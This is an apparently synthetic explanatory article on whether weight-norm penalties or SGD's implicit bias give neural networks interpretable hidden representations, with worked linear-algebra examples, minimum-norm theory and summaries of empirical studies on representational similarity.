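# Whether weight-norm penalties or SGD lead neural networks to interpretable latent structure

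## What it means for a network to expose a latent variable

A latent variable is one of the few underlying quantities that generated a set of data, or that determine the correct output for it. For example, a set of 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images might each show one white disc on a black background, with the discs varying only in size and horizontal position. Each image has 4,096 brightness values, but size and position determine all of them. A neural network that processes these images turns each one into a list of internal activations, called the hidden representation, and then into an output. Someone who looks inside the network would like to find size and position there, but they may not be present in any readable form, even when every output is correct.

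Two parts of ordinary training might produce the readable form. One is a penalty on large weights, which engineers usually add to limit overfitting. The other is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure for adjusting weights, which may reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well.

Safety researchers care about a network's internal structure because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a new setting, so correct outputs are weak evidence about what it has learned. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in modular or entangled internal structures. It asks which training conditions reliably produce each, and lists initialisation scale, learning-rate schedules, data ordering and architectural bottlenecks as candidates.

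### The network and its matrices

The simplest network with a hidden layer has two layers of weights. A matrix W₁ multiplies the input x to give the hidden representation h = W₁x, and a matrix W₂ multiplies h to give the output W₂h. Each entry of h is the activation of one hidden neuron. With an input of 4,096 pixels and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, W₁ has 409,600 weights.

Because this network is linear, it can add up the brightness of all the pixels to get the disc's area, but it cannot divide by that area, which is necessary to find the disc's horizontal position. Practical networks therefore put a nonlinear function between the layers, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: h = max(0, W₁x).

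The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank one because its second column is double its first, so it maps every input onto the line through the origin and (2, 1). Two hidden neurons that receive its outputs therefore carry only one number between them. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation, W = USVᵀ, with reflections counted as rotations. The stretch factors on the diagonal of S are the singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The example matrix has singular values 5 and 0. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, in this case 4 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 25, and it always equals the sum of the squared singular values.

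### Why correct outputs leave the interior open

For simplicity, suppose an earlier stage has reduced each image to x = (size, position), and a linear two-layer network only has to reproduce both numbers. Disc A has size 4 and position 1; disc B has size 1 and position 2. The obvious solution makes both matrices the identity, so h is (4, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B.

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x, but it changes the hidden representation from h to Qh. The table compares the obvious network with two altered ones. In one, Q is a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). In the other, Q is a stretch that multiplies the first neuron by 10 and divides the second by 10.

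| Network | h for disc A | h for disc B | Inner product of A and B | Sum of squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | 6 | 4 |
| Rotated | (1.6, 3.8) | (−1, 2) | 6 | 4 |
| Stretched | (40, 0.1) | (10, 0.2) | 400.02 | 200.02 |

All three networks return the right answers. The fourth column shows one entry of the similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between the hidden representations of every pair of inputs. Rotation leaves the similarity matrix and the sum of squared weights unchanged, but the stretch changes both. A penalty on weight norm therefore has a different value for the stretched network than for the other two, but the same value for the identity and the rotation.

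Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete set of perfect solutions for two-layer linear networks. These solutions can differ by more than the choice of Q, because the hidden layer may also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided W₂ cancels them. To demonstrate this, they chose weights that place items correctly in a hierarchy while the hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix is unique only within narrower classes of solutions, such as the minimum weight-norm solutions (the perfect fits with the smallest total squared norm).

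ReLU removes much of this freedom. In the rotated network, disc B's first activation is −1. ReLU sets it to zero, and the output layer then returns (1.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 2). Reordering the neurons still preserves the function exactly, as does multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. So does adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class on the training set. Keeping the classes fixed is a looser requirement than keeping the outputs fixed, but changes that preserved the function exactly were also enough to produce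 a similarity matrix that did not reflect the task.

These constructions prove that disorderly solutions exist, but not how often SGD ends at one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it did. On the website Picbreeder, users bred images by picking the ones they liked. Each image was the output of a small network that maps a pixel's coordinates to its colour, and one lineage had produced a skull. The researchers gave the same architecture fresh random weights and used SGD to train it to match the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

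In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth; changing a single weight could open the mouth and leave the rest intact. In the SGD network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any one weight distorted the whole picture. The SGD network for the skull might also be organised, but along different axes, as in the rotated disc network. Kumar and colleagues tested this by re-plotting the activations along their directions of greatest variation and by changing the weights along random directions. The disorder remained, which makes a plain rotation an unlikely explanation. However, they analysed only three images in depth, and people had chosen the evolved networks' ancestors by taste over many generations. The comparison shows that SGD can miss an organised solution within its reach,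 but not how often this happens.

### Dimension, geometry and axes

"Readable" has several senses, and a network may be readable in one but not the others. The weakest is recovery of dimension, where the hidden representations vary in as many independent ways as there are latent variables. If the activation vectors of 100 hidden neurons for the disc images all lie in a plane, an interpreter can conclude that there are two latent variables without knowing what they are.

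Rank can overstate the number of variables when the vectors lie on a curved sheet, because even a two-dimensional sheet can curve through many linear directions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, dealt with curvature by counting neighbours. Doubling a small radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a two-dimensional sheet. They trained a network to predict video of moving physical systems, at 49,152 pixel values per frame, and applied a neighbour-based estimator to its hidden vectors. The estimates were accurate for systems whose number of variables was known, such as a swinging pendulum, which has two. Shrinking the hidden layer to the number of variables did not work, because predictions broke down before the layer got that small.

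Recovery of geometry is a stricter standard, which requires distances and angles between hidden representations to match those between the latent variables, up to a rotation and one overall scale. The rotated disc network meets this standard. Its first neuron mixes size and position, but the weighted sum 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ gives the size exactly (for disc A, 0.96 + 3.04 = 4). Such a weighted sum, fitted to examples with known sizes, is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what information each layer of a network makes available.

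Neuroscientists have studied the same relation between single cells and whole populations. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that sets of neurons with different response patterns can produce the same pairwise distances, and that these distances capture the information available to linear decoders. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) makes this link more precise by showing that several popular measures of similarity between networks amount to the average agreement between their best linear readouts.

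A successful probe does not imply good geometry, though. A probe also works on the stretched network, where dividing the first neuron by 10 gives size and multiplying the second by 10 gives position. But an error of 0.2 in each activation changes the size estimate by only 0.02 and the position estimate by 2, which is as large as disc B's position itself. So a successful probe shows that a variable is present in linear form, while good geometry also shows that no variable is encoded at so small a scale that noise overwhelms it.

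Probes have other limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, classes probe accuracy as correlational evidence because the network may hold the information without using it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information may also be present in a nonlinear form, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that it is absent. Fitting a probe for size also requires images with known sizes, so the interpreter must already suspect that size matters.

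When a network recovers the axes, each latent variable has its own neuron, so an interpreter can order the discs by size by sorting the images on the size neuron's activity. In the rotated network, each neuron mixes the variables. The first neuron computes 0.6 × size − 0.8 × position, so it gives 0.6 both for a disc of size 5 at position 3 and for one of size 1 at position 0. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) grades encoders by how well they identify the underlying factors, and gives its top grade only when every coordinate is a single latent variable times a constant, in any order. It ranks linear mixtures lower, although they keep all the information.

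*DSReg* (2026) describes a representation that mixes an object's position with the lighting. It predicts the scene as well as an unmixed one, but a controller allowed to change only one coordinate cannot move the object without also changing the light. The paper also notes that when the latent variables follow standardised Gaussian distributions, rotating the representation leaves its statistics unchanged, so only a signal that is sensitive to rotation can identify the right axes. A layer cannot give each variable its own neuron if it stores more features than it has neurons, which it does by giving the features overlapping directions (superposition).

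An interpreter learns more from geometry than from dimension, and more still from axes, but a network can expose the axes without preserving the geometry. The stretched network, for example, has one latent variable per neuron but badly distorted distances.

None of them guarantees a variable that people have a concept for. Newson, Gousseau and colleagues (2019), in *Processing Simple Geometric Attributes with Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on 3,000 images of centred discs of varying size, with a single number as the compressed code. The code tracked the discs' area, whereas a person would probably have described them by radius. Area is easy to convert to radius, but other codes may be harder to translate into familiar variables. Chen and colleagues point out that a pendulum's state is usually written as angle and angular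 velocity but could equally be written with kinetic and potential energy. They had no established list of variables to check against for the flames and lava lamps in their videos.

### An explicit penalty or an implicit bias

The first candidate cause is an L2 penalty, a term λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) added to the loss, where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.04 for the identity disc network and about 2 for the stretched one. The penalty's gradient shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each step multiplies every weight by 0.998 and adds the update from the data loss. Under plain SGD, the L2 penalty is equivalent to weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a fixed fraction per step, but the two differ under Adam.

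The disc autoencoder offers a small piece of evidence for the penalty. Newson and colleagues removed all discs with radii between 11 and 18 pixels from the training set, then tested whether the network could reconstruct them. Without a penalty it failed, and over five runs the relation between disc and code was sometimes incoherent across the gap. An L2 penalty on all the weights made the code smooth, but the reconstructions were still mediocre. Penalising only the encoder, the half that compresses, worked best, and the code again followed area. This suggests that a penalty can help make the code for a single variable smooth, but because the code had only one number, the experiment could not test whether a penalty leads to the right number of dimensions or separates two variables.

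The second candidate is the implicit bias of SGD, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than a term in the loss. At each step, SGD draws a small random batch of examples, computes the slope of the batch's loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. Suppose a network has one weight, w = 1, and outputs wx. The loss is half the squared error, and there are two training examples, x = 2 with target 4 and x = 1 with target 1.5. The slope is −4 on the first example and −0.5 on the second, so with one example per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to either 1.4 or 1.05. The average slope is −2.25, and gradient noise is the random departure from that average, here 1.75 in either direction.

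Initialisation scale, the typical size of the random weights at the start of training, can also bias the solution. A chain with one hidden neuron, whose output is w₂w₁x, reproduces its input perfectly whenever its two weights have product 1. When the chain is trained on this task, gradient descent in very small steps takes w₁ = w₂ = 0.01 to roughly (1, 1), and takes w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 to roughly (2.85, 0.35). The squared weights sum to about 2 in the first case and 8.25 in the second, although neither run used a penalty. Researchers call small-initialisation training "rich" because the task determines the hidden neuron's weight, as it did in the first run. They call the second run's behaviour, in which w₁ stayed close to its random starting value, "lazy".

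## What minimum weight norm determines in a linear network

A weight-norm penalty discourages the stretched disc network but has no effect on the rotation. Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. In the perfect solutions with the smallest weight norm, the data determine every distance and angle between the hidden representations, so these solutions differ only by a rotation.

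The proof works for any dataset, but it assumes squared-error loss and a hidden layer with at least as many neurons as the smaller of the input and output layers. A perfect solution here is one with the lowest error any linear map can reach, even if that error is above zero.

### Four classes of perfect solution

Input directions can be relevant, irrelevant or unobserved. Suppose a network must report the size of a disc in images that also vary in background brightness. Size is a relevant direction. Brightness is irrelevant because it varies in the training data but does not affect the target. A corner pixel that is black in every training image is an unobserved direction. Braun and colleagues define four classes of perfect solution, which differ in how they treat these three kinds of direction.

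The general solutions are all the weights that fit the data perfectly. W₁ can map the relevant directions into the hidden layer through any matrix that keeps them distinct, and it can also include irrelevant directions if W₂ can cancel them. For example, suppose the target is x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. A network with h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and output h₁ − h₂ always outputs x₁. Its second neuron carries only x₂, which lets W₂ subtract x₂ from the first neuron. This network's squared weights add up to 5, whereas a network that used one neuron for x₁ and ignored x₂ would need only 2.

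Least-squares solutions have the smallest possible ‖W₂W₁‖², the squared norm of the network's input-output map. This condition stops the output from responding to input directions absent from the training data, so it can change what the network does with new inputs. The hidden representations of the training inputs remain as free as in a general solution. The wasteful network above is a least-squares solution because its two matrices multiply to (1, 0), and no smaller matrix fits the target.

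Minimum representation-norm solutions minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X is the matrix with one training input per column. The first term is the total squared hidden activity over the training set. Irrelevant directions now disappear from the hidden layer, because representing them would increase this activity. W₁ can still have arbitrary weights on unobserved directions, because those weights produce no activity during training.

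Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity in an L2 penalty. They have no weights on unobserved directions either.

| Class | Quantity at its minimum | Freedom in the hidden representations of training inputs | Similarity matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | None beyond the error | Almost any arrangement | Depends on the weights |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost any arrangement | Depends on the weights |
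| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Rotation | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Rotation | Unique |

A chain with one hidden neuron shows the difference between penalizing the function a network computes and penalizing its individual weights. If the chain must multiply its input by 4, then w₂w₁ = 4 for every perfect solution, so a penalty on the squared product is always 16. The sum w₁² + w₂² depends on how the product is split between the two weights. It is 17 for weights of 4 and 1, and reaches its minimum of 8 when both weights are 2.

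### Deriving the minimum weight-norm form

The argument is much the same for matrices. Let M be the least-squares map, the smallest-norm matrix that best fits the data. Let M = USVᵀ be its singular value decomposition, keeping only the r nonzero singular values. Weights on unobserved directions would add to the norm without improving the fit, so a minimum weight-norm solution must have W₂W₁ = M.

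Braun and colleagues find the minimum with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. At the minimum, any small change to the weights that lowers the norm must also spoil the fit. This gives two conditions, in which C is a matrix that combines the multipliers with the covariance of the inputs:

W₁ = W₂ᵀC and W₂ = CW₁ᵀ.

Multiplying the condition for W₁ on the right by W₁ᵀ gives W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀCW₁ᵀ. Multiplying the condition for W₂ on the left by W₂ᵀ gives W₂ᵀW₂ = W₂ᵀCW₁ᵀ. The right-hand sides are identical, so

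W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂.

The condition W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ is the matrix version of the equal split in the chain. Each diagonal entry of W₁W₁ᵀ is the sum of a hidden neuron's squared incoming weights, and the matching entry of W₂ᵀW₂ is the sum of its squared outgoing weights, so each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm.

The equation also means that W₁ and W₂ have the same singular values and the same singular vectors on the side that faces the hidden layer. Call the singular values G and those vectors R. Then W₁ = RGFᵀ and W₂ = AGRᵀ for some matrices A and F with perpendicular unit columns. The columns of R are also perpendicular unit vectors, so RᵀR is the identity, and the product W₂W₁ is AG²Fᵀ. This has to equal USVᵀ, which makes A = U, F = V and G = √S. Every minimum weight-norm solution therefore has the form

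W₁ = R√S Vᵀ, W₂ = U√S Rᵀ.

R has one row per hidden neuron and one column per nonzero singular value, and can otherwise be chosen freely. If the hidden layer has 100 neurons and M has rank two, R places a two-dimensional representation in a 100-dimensional space. The hidden activity then has two dimensions, provided the training inputs vary in both relevant directions. This matches the number of latent variables only if each variable has an independent effect on the output.

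The similarity matrix follows by substitution. The hidden representations are the columns of W₁X, so their inner products are

XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X = XᵀV√S RᵀR √S VᵀX = XᵀVSVᵀX.

R drops out, and everything that remains comes from the data. If some singular values are equal, V is not unique, but VSVᵀ still is, because it is the only positive square root of MᵀM. At the minimum, the squared norm of each of the two weight matrices is the sum of the singular values of M, so the smallest total squared norm is twice that sum.

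### An example with two inputs

For example, suppose the target map is M = diag(4, 1), which multiplies the first input by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and the training inputs are the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then U and V are both the identity, and √S = diag(2, 1). If R is also the identity, both weight matrices are diag(2, 1).

We can apply the shear Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] by replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The function stays the same because the new matrices still multiply to diag(4, 1).

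| | Minimum-norm network | Sheared network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W₁ | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2, 1], [0, 1]] |
| W₂ | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2, −2], [0, 1]] |
| h for input (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| h for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Similarity matrix | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | [[4, 2], [2, 2]] |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | 10 | 15 |
| ‖W₂W₁‖² | 17 | 17 |

The two inputs have nothing in common, and neither do their targets. Their hidden representations are at right angles in the minimum-norm network but at 45 degrees in the sheared network, where someone comparing the activity would probably conclude that the network treats the inputs as related. The two networks have different weight norms, but the norm of the whole function is 17 for both.

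The example also shows that a unique geometry can differ from the geometry of the latent variables. Suppose the two inputs are the latent variables. A unit change in either one has length 1 at the input. The corresponding lengths are 2 and 1 in the hidden layer, and 4 and 1 at the output, so each hidden length is the geometric mean of the input and output lengths. Recovery of geometry, as defined earlier, allows only one overall scale, so this network does not achieve it. The minimum-norm disc network did, but only because that task weighted size and position equally. In general, minimum weight norm stretches each latent variable according to how strongly the output depends on it, so a variable with little influence on the output has a correspondingly weak signal in the hidden layer.

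The similarity matrix also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the map stays the same but the second training input changes from (0, 1) to (0, 4), the targets become (4, 0) and (0, 4). The minimum weight-norm solution still has W₁ = diag(2, 1), but its similarity matrix becomes diag(4, 16). The minimum representation-norm solution has W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(2, 2), so its similarity matrix is diag(4, 4). The diagonal entries are equal because the two targets are equally large. With the original unit vectors, the two classes of solution coincide, as Braun and colleagues show for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. An L2 penalty on unwhitened inputs thus favours a similarity matrix that depends on both the structure of the task and the statistics of the inputs.

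### The elephant in the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues used their hierarchy task to show how much general and least-squares solutions can vary. The task has 16 items at the ends of a branching tree. A pea, for instance, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. Each item's input is 16 random numbers, which hold no information about the tree. Its target is a list of 31 ones and zeros marking which nodes of the tree the item falls under.

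The hidden layer has 16 neurons, so its activity over the whole dataset is a 16-by-16 grid, and the researchers drew an elephant on that grid. They used regression to find a W₁ that roughly reproduced the picture and a W₂ that produced the targets from it, then ran gradient descent on both until the fit was perfect. The elephant was still visible after training. The similarity matrix also had a clear pattern, but it didn't match the tree.

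They then drew random members of the two unique classes. In both, the activity grid looked like noise because R was random. The similarity matrix of the minimum representation-norm solution still reproduced the hierarchy, with items closer in the tree being more similar. For the minimum weight-norm solution, the matrix reflected both the hierarchy and the random inputs, as the formula XᵀVSVᵀX implies. How orderly neural activity looks is therefore poor evidence for or against task structure. The inner products are more informative, but only if there is reason to think the network has low norm.

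This creates a problem for methods that compare networks through their activity. Braun and colleagues simulated small networks, with 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, drifting at random among perfect solutions to a regression task. At each step, they correlated the representational distances of pairs of networks. When either network was a least-squares solution, the correlation varied unpredictably, even if both computed the same function. It stayed constant when both networks came from the unique classes, although a minimum weight-norm solution and a minimum representation-norm solution for the same function still did not match perfectly.

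Another common test measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's activity from another's. Its score depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions were the best predictors because their hidden layers also represent the irrelevant inputs, which gives the regression more dimensions to use. A high score can therefore come from irrelevant information in the hidden layer.

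These results do not show that training produces a low-norm solution. Braun and colleagues made no assumption about the learning algorithm, and they constructed most of their example networks directly from the formulas. Their theorem identifies the perfect fits with the smallest norm, but SGD could stop at a different perfect fit. A penalty of any fixed strength also gives up some accuracy for smaller weights, so its optimum is close to, but not exactly, a minimum weight-norm solution. Braun and colleagues also prove that tolerance to random noise in the weights selects the minimum representation-norm class, so a penalty is not the only possible way to get a unique similarity matrix.

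### Whether uniqueness survives a nonlinearity

There is no equivalent theorem for ReLU networks, where a full description of the perfect solutions is intractable even with two layers. The MNIST experiment offers some evidence instead. Braun and colleagues first trained a network from small random weights for 30 epochs on 50,000 images, and its similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. To reshape its activity into elephants, they had to search for another solution, starting from this sensibly structured one.

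Changes that disrupt the similarity matrix but preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling or duplicating neurons, also increase the weight norm. Take a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, so that the sum of squared weights is 2. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one raises the sum to 4.25. Duplicating the neuron and halving both outgoing weights raises it to 2.5. Extra neurons with no outgoing weights add the squares of their incoming weights, and weights on pixels that are black in every image add their own squares. A norm penalty would discourage all of these changes. This makes it plausible that low norm also gives orderly representations in ReLU networks, but it doesn't show that those representations are unique.

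The minimum-norm solution is not always unique. Suppose a ReLU network with one input and one output must fit the targets 0, 0, 1 and 3 at inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each hidden neuron has a bias, a constant that sets where the neuron switches on, and the penalty ignores biases, as penalties often do. One solution adds two neurons, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2). Its four weights all equal 1, so the squared weights sum to 4. Another solution uses the single neuron √2·max(0, x − 1.5) with an outgoing weight of √2, and its squared weights also sum to 4.

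No solution can have a squared weight norm below 4. The average slope of the output is 0 between inputs 0 and 1 and 2 between inputs 2 and 3, so the slope must change by at least 2 in total. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a changes the slope by |wa| and adds w² + a² to the squared norm, which is at least 2|wa|. Both networks are therefore minimum-norm solutions, but their hidden representations have different dimensions. For inputs 2 and 3, the similarity matrix is [[1, 2], [2, 5]] in the two-neuron network and [[0.5, 1.5], [1.5, 4.5]] in the other. The networks agree on every training point but can differ elsewhere. At x = 1.5, one outputs 0.5 and the other 0. In a linear network, minimum norm also determines the function away from the training data, so two minimum-norm solutions could not differ in this way.

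Whether penalties make trained nonlinear networks more alike in practice is a separate question. The largest relevant experiment used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed each hidden state into the next step. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 of these networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking position from velocity. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starts to the same low error and measured how much the 50 differed, which they call solution degeneracy.

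They measured it at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured the spread of the resulting errors. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's hidden state changes over time, then calculated the distance between two networks' rules after the best rotation. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent matrices after the best reordering of neurons.

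Regularisation reduced the variation at all three levels. Huang and colleagues tried penalising the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values (the nuclear norm) and the sum of the absolute weights (L1). Both penalties had this effect on the delayed comparison task, and the results on the other tasks were similar. Huang and Rajan (2026), in an article of the same title, therefore recommend regularisation to researchers looking for a mechanism that independently trained networks share.

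This result points in the same direction as the linear theorem, but it is weak evidence about an L2 penalty, because Huang and colleagues did not test one and trained their networks without weight decay. Of the two penalties they used, the nuclear norm is more closely related to L2, since the minimum squared norm of a two-layer linear network with product M is twice the sum of M's singular values. In the recurrent networks, however, the penalty applied to a single matrix that the network reuses, not to the product of two layers. Part of the drop in weight distance may also come from the matrices being smaller, since smaller matrices tend to be closer together whatever their structure.

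The drop in dynamical variation is harder to explain away, but Huang and colleagues point out that two networks can have similar representational geometry and different dynamics, or the reverse. When they compared the hidden representations using a correlation-based measure, the factors that had made dynamics more consistent did not have the same effect.

Their other results show that the levels are only loosely connected. When they rescaled the networks so that training reshaped the hidden representation more strongly, the 50 networks became more alike in their dynamics, but their weights became less alike and their behaviour on longer trials varied more. When they held the strength of this reshaping constant, wider networks were more alike on all three measures.

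Image classifiers can perform equally well and still differ a good deal internally. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, NeurIPS 2025). Each network reduced an image to a two-number embedding and scored each class by the embedding's inner product with a vector for that class. Ten training runs differed only in their random seed.

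Images of the same class formed clusters, and in all ten runs cats were next to dogs and cars were next to trucks. The positions of other clusters varied between runs. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, but between cars and horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. This measure is 1 when one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, so a rotation cannot explain the difference.

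Nielsen and colleagues relate this to a theorem about the same kind of classifier. If two classifiers assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the embedding space, then their embeddings must be linear transformations of each other. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee this. The proof starts with a classifier whose class vectors are spread around a circle, copies it with the classes in a different order, and lengthens the class vectors in both. As the length went from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation stayed near 0.001. Long class vectors give nearly all the probability to the top class, so the different ranking of the remaining classes barely affects the divergence.

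The construction depends on large norms, which a weight penalty discourages, so it is not a counterexample to the idea that low norm aligns representations. The CIFAR-10 networks aren't a close test of that idea either. Nielsen and colleagues list the Adam optimiser, 20,000 steps and a batch size of 32 in their training settings, but no weight penalty. The two-dimensional embedding for ten classes is also narrower than the linear theorem allows. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than at any point in the simulation, so although they were equally accurate, they did not compute nearly the same function.

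Wider networks also seem to help here. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers on points in a plane, with 20 random seeds at each width from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. Networks with wider layers were more similar to one another, both in the probabilities they assigned and in their representations, even though the embedding had two dimensions at every width.

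## How an L2 penalty removes dimensions

Minimizing the weight norm determines how a linear network represents a function it already fits perfectly. An L2 penalty of fixed strength shrinks the weights further, which makes the fit less accurate. In a two-layer linear network, this shrinkage removes whole dimensions from the hidden representation, starting with those that influence the output least.

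### From squared weights to singular values

The formula for the smallest total squared norm, twice the sum of the singular values, also has a short direct proof. Let W = USVᵀ have r nonzero singular values s₁, …, sᵣ, and let W₂W₁ = W. The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so

s₁ + … + sᵣ = tr(UᵀWV) = tr((UᵀW₂)(W₁V)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trace of a product is at most the product of the two Frobenius norms. Multiplying by Uᵀ or V cannot increase a Frobenius norm, because the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors. Therefore

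s₁ + … + sᵣ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

The last step holds because (‖W₁‖ − ‖W₂‖)² cannot be negative. Both inequalities become equalities when W₁ = √S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S. This choice is possible whenever the hidden layer has at least r neurons. The minimum of ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) over all factorisations of W is therefore the sum of W's singular values, called its nuclear norm.

Now suppose a network has to learn a target map M from whitened inputs, with the loss

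½‖W₂W₁ − M‖² + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

By the identity, minimising this over the two weight matrices is the same as minimising ½‖W − M‖² + λ(s₁ + … + sᵣ) over their product W. For any fixed set of singular values, W is closest to M when the two matrices share their singular vectors. The problem then splits into one small problem per direction. If M has singular value s in some direction, the network's singular value t must minimise

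½(t − s)² + λt, with t ≥ 0.

The slope of this expression is t − s + λ. If s is larger than λ, the minimum is at t = s − λ, where the slope is zero. Otherwise the expression never decreases as t grows from zero, so the minimum is at t = 0. Each singular value s thus becomes max(s − λ, 0), which is called soft thresholding.

For M = diag(4, 1, 0.3) and λ = 0.5, the penalised network has singular values 3.5, 0.5 and 0. The table also shows the result of replacing the two layers with a single matrix and applying the same penalty to its squared entries.

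| | First direction | Second direction | Third direction | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target M | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| One matrix, s/(1 + λ) | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Two matrices, max(s − λ, 0) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

With one matrix, the penalty shrinks every direction by the same proportion and removes none. A small weight ε reduces the error term by about sε and adds λε²/2 to the penalty, so a small enough weight always lowers the total loss. In a chain of two weights of size ε, the product is only ε², so the error term falls by about sε² while the penalty rises by λε². The penalty therefore removes the direction unless s is larger than λ.

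The threshold depends only on the size of a singular value, so the penalty can remove a real latent variable as well as noise. Suppose the third direction is a faint tint that the network must report along with a disc's size and position. If its singular value is 0.3, the penalty removes it exactly as it would remove noise of that size. More data may help, because averaging over more examples shrinks the noise but not the tint, and a smaller λ could then keep the tint and still remove the noise. At λ = 0.5, however, the tint stays out of the hidden layer no matter how many examples there are. Measuring the target tint in units half as large would double its singular value to 0.6 and bring it back at a strength of 0.1.

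Soft thresholding also distorts the relative lengths of the directions that survive. In the perfect fit with the smallest norm, unit changes in the first two variables produce changes of length 2 and 1 in the hidden layer. With λ = 0.5, these lengths become √3.5 and √0.5, or about 1.87 and 0.71, so their ratio grows from 2 to about 2.6.

### Whether training reaches the threshold

The identity is an old result from research on filling in incomplete matrices, and on its own it describes only the best possible weights. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) extends it to weights during training. The extension holds for any differentiable loss and any surrounding network, as long as the two matrices are multiplied together directly.

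They first show that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ at every point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Minimum weight-norm solutions satisfy this balance condition, which makes the L2 penalty equal to λ times the nuclear norm of the product W₂W₁. The local minima of the L2-penalised loss also correspond to those of the nuclear-norm-penalised loss, provided the comparison includes only matrices whose rank is at most the hidden layer's width. Splitting the matrix into two factors therefore adds no bad local minima.

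They then track the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ under gradient descent with very small steps. The contributions from the data loss cancel, leaving only the penalty's, so the difference decays as e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, it halves about every 3,500 steps. The L2 penalty can therefore start to act as a nuclear-norm penalty long before training converges. This matters for language models because developers usually stop training them before convergence.

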